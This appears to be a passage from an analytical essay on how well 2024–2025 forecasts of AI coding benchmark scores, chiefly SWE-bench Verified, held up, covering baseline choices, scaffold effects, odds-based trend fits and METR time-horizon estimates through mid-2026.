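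For the plain-scaffold forecast, the researchers ran 17 models with a shell, a Python interpreter and an editing tool, and stopped each run after 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in this setup, while the best known public scaffold using it scored 62.2%. The best-agent forecast also included public leaderboard results like the 62.2% score.

The best-agent forecast of 87% was 6 points too high, which is less than the method's typical error. The paper's introduction gives the forecast as 85%, which would make the error 4 points. The plain-scaffold forecast of 54% was 22 points too low, judging by the 76.4% that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored in Vals AI's shell loop. This comparison is rough because the loop differs from the researchers' scaffold. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from March 2025, had already scored 54.4% in the same loop, and the top score on Epoch AI's stricter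 board was 65% by November 2025.

The two forecasts implied that elaborate scaffolds would still add 33 points in January 2026. The actual difference between Anthropic's score for Opus 4.5 and the model's score in the plain loop was 4.5 points. Developers had trained their models to work with a shell and correct their own mistakes, which older models could do well only with help from a scaffold. People who vote on chat answers hardly test those skills, so a rating based on their votes would underestimate what a newer model could do as an agent.

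The same change may help explain why the other forecast was too high. Leaderboard scores rose in 2024 because of better scaffolds as well as better models, and a curve fitted to those scores extends both trends. By late 2025, improving the scaffold could raise scores only a little further. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models such as o1 might make their forecasts too low. That was right for the plain scaffold but not for the best agents.

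They also predicted when scores would reach 90%. They gave March 2026 for the best agents (95% interval October 2025 to September 2027), and Mythos Preview passed 90% a few weeks later. They gave January 2028 for the plain scaffold, but Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, scored 95.0% in Vals AI's loop about a year and a half earlier.

### Why the forecasts for 2025 were too high

Survey participants expected rapid progress for several reasons. Some thought that reasoning models would be especially good at this kind of task. Others pointed out that AI companies were optimising for the benchmark, and that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve, rising quickly in the middle. Epoch AI considered these arguments broadly correct and was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty tasks were the cause, and suggested that models still fell short on some problems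 or that the difference was partly due to luck.

Verified was the only one of the survey's five benchmarks where the median forecast was too high, so general optimism about AI cannot explain the error. Forecasters expected 62% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the outcome was 82%. They also underestimated OSWorld, which tests computer use, by about 13 points, and were almost exactly right about the other two.

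The choice of starting score probably contributed. The record was 55.0% when the survey opened, and OpenAI announced 71.7% for its o3 preview while the survey was still running. AI Digest reports that forecasts became more bullish after that. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that about two thirds of the ranked participants, 275 of 413, answered after the announcement. One of them, Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, came tenth overall, but his worst result was on the Verified question, where he predicted too much progress.

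No model available to customers matched the o3 preview's score of 71.7% until May 2025, so anyone who treated that score as the normal level for December 2024 started their forecast about five months ahead of the trend.

Kaliaperumal later estimated that the odds grew 5.8-fold per year, which gives an idea of how much the starting score matters. One year of that growth raises 55.0% to 88%, the same as the survey median, and 71.7% to 94%, about the same as the Metaculus median. The close agreement is partly coincidence, because nobody had this estimate at the time and most survey participants knew about o3. But it suggests that the forecasters had a reasonable growth rate in mind.

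### The starting score of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the AI 2027 scenario, calls progress on Verified "surprisingly slow" in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It gives 72% as the starting point and 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, as the best result by the deadline. That is a gain of 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted 13. Across all its numerical predictions, the organisation estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

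Other people started from different scores. The scenario did not give a baseline, and wingspan assumed about 65%, which Augment Code's agent had reached in March 2025. The reader who extended the Sonnet scores noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached 70.3% with selection among several attempts. The table compares each starting score with the best result of a similar kind by the end of August.

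| Starting score | Best result by the deadline | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72%, used by AI Futures Project | 74.5% | 13.0 | 2.5 | 19% |
| 70.3%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with selection | 80.2% | 14.7 | 9.9 | 67% |
| 65%, used by wingspan | 75% | 20.0 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 62.3%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, single attempt | 74.5% | 22.7 | 12.2 | 54% |

The 72% is presumably the o3 preview again. Using it as the baseline makes the prediction look modest and the outcome very poor. Going from 72% to 85% in five months would raise the odds about 6.7-fold per year, close to the long-run trend, while starting from 62.3% would require about 19-fold per year. With the lower baseline, more of the later progress counts in the forecast's favor, but the predicted rise is also much more dramatic.

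The deadline was also unclear. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, replied to wingspan that "mid 2025" was supposed to mean the end of August, and apologised for not having said so. He agreed that the results were a reason to expect slightly slower progress, but thought a few early data points could not show that the whole timeline was unlikely.

*Checking in on AI-2027* judged the forecast more favorably. It used a score of 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025 and concluded that the prediction was one month late and three points too high. Anthropic's single-attempt score for that model was 77.2%, so the 82% almost certainly involved selection among multiple attempts. If scores with selection count, the matching baseline is 70.3%. Scores missed 85% by the deadline in all of these versions.

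### The length of tasks models can complete

A different way to track progress is to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, do this by fitting an S-curve for each model, which in terms of odds is

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^β

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1.

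Researchers at METR mainly used 170 tasks of their own, and had timed people doing most of them. They repeated the analysis on Verified with the annotators' time estimates and published scores from late 2023 through 2024. The time horizon on Verified doubled about every 70 days, a rate of 37-fold per year. On their own tasks, it doubled every 143 days for models from 2024, a rate of about sixfold per year.

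Kwa and colleagues warn that the annotators' time estimates probably make the Verified trend look too fast. METR's contractors needed more time for the easiest tasks than the annotators had estimated. This matters most for weak models, which solve mainly easy tasks.

Suppose a weak model's horizon is 10 minutes according to the labels, but those tasks really take 40 minutes. A stronger model comes out 280 days later with a horizon of 160 minutes, and the labels for tasks of that length are accurate. The labeled horizon has then doubled four times, or once every 70 days, while the real horizon has doubled twice, or once every 140 days. These numbers are invented, but a labeling error of this size could account for the whole gap between 70 and 143 days.

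How long an issue takes depends on how well the person working on it knows the code. When METR compared people on a small set of its own internal issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

Progress on METR's own tasks showed no slowdown in 2025 to match the one on Verified. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time on those tasks at about 135 days for that year. The missed forecasts are therefore less likely to have reflected a general stall in AI coding ability.

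### What changed in April 2026

Verified scores were not levelling off at the end of 2025, although it was reasonable to think so at the time. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026. The forecasters had been wrong about the dates but right that scores above 85% were close. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja had given an 85% probability that a leading system would pass 90% by the end of August 2026, and one did so almost five months before that deadline.

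In Vals AI's plain loop, Opus 4.5 solved 382 of the 500 tasks and failed 118, which gives odds of success of 3.24. Opus 5 solved 485 and failed 15, which gives odds of 32.3. The odds rose tenfold in the eight months from November 2025 to July 2026, equivalent to about 32-fold in a year.

Kaliaperumal's 5.8-fold yearly rise in the odds would have taken Opus 4.5's score only to about 91% by July. The fit covers a longer period and is fairly loose, with a straight line accounting for 78% of the variation in the log odds (R² = 0.78). Its figure for Opus 4.5 is 76.8%, which matches neither Anthropic's 80.9% nor Vals AI's 76.4%.

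The tenfold figure is uncertain too, because odds near 100% depend on very few tasks. If Opus 5 had failed five more, its odds would have been 24 instead of 32.3, and the rise would have been 7.4-fold. That is also the score Anthropic reported for it, 96.0%. Anthropic's single-attempt figures go back further than Vals AI's comparison and make it possible to split the climb into three periods:

| Period | Score | Rise in the odds | Equivalent rise per year |
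|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 to May 2025 | 33.4% to 72.7% | 5.3-fold | 6.2-fold |
| May to November 2025 | 72.7% to 80.9% | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold |
| November 2025 to July 2026 | 80.9% to 96.0% | 5.7-fold | 13-fold |

Growth slowed in the second half of 2025, the period that decided most of the forecasts, then sped up enough for scores to slightly pass the earlier trend by April 2026. An S-curve fitted in May 2025, extending the growth rate from the first period, would have predicted 87% for November 2025, 93% for April 2026 and 96% for July 2026. The actual scores were 80.9%, 93.9% and 96.0%. The curve would therefore have been 6 points too high in November, much like the forecasts from the survey and from Pimpale and colleagues, and within about a point in 2026.

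This agreement partly reflects hindsight. The line is drawn through only Anthropic's models, and the company changed its tools and effort settings over that period. Some of the 2026 scores may also include fixes the models remembered. If so, the forecasts were more accurate about the benchmark than about the ability it was meant to measure. Still, the simplest reading is that the forecasters had the trend about right and that 2025 ended during a pause.

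Scores can pause like this because a record changes only when a company announces a better model. A forecast therefore looks better if its deadline falls shortly after a major release than shortly before one. Counting only public releases would add about two months to the delays for the 88% and 90% forecasts, because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and customers did not have a model above 90% until Fable 5 in June.

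Some people had meanwhile revised their expectations about AI in general because of the shortfall. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote after GPT-5's release that if progress in 2025 had been very fast, models would already have mostly saturated Verified without extra computing power for each task. They had not, and METR's time horizons had also grown less than that scenario required. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He later raised it to a little under 30% in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, mainly because models had become much better at large programming tasks whose results are easy to check.

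Cotra also went from overestimating benchmark progress for 2025 to underestimating progress in the software engineering forecasts she made in January 2026. Ten months before those forecasts were due, she called them "much too conservative" in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).
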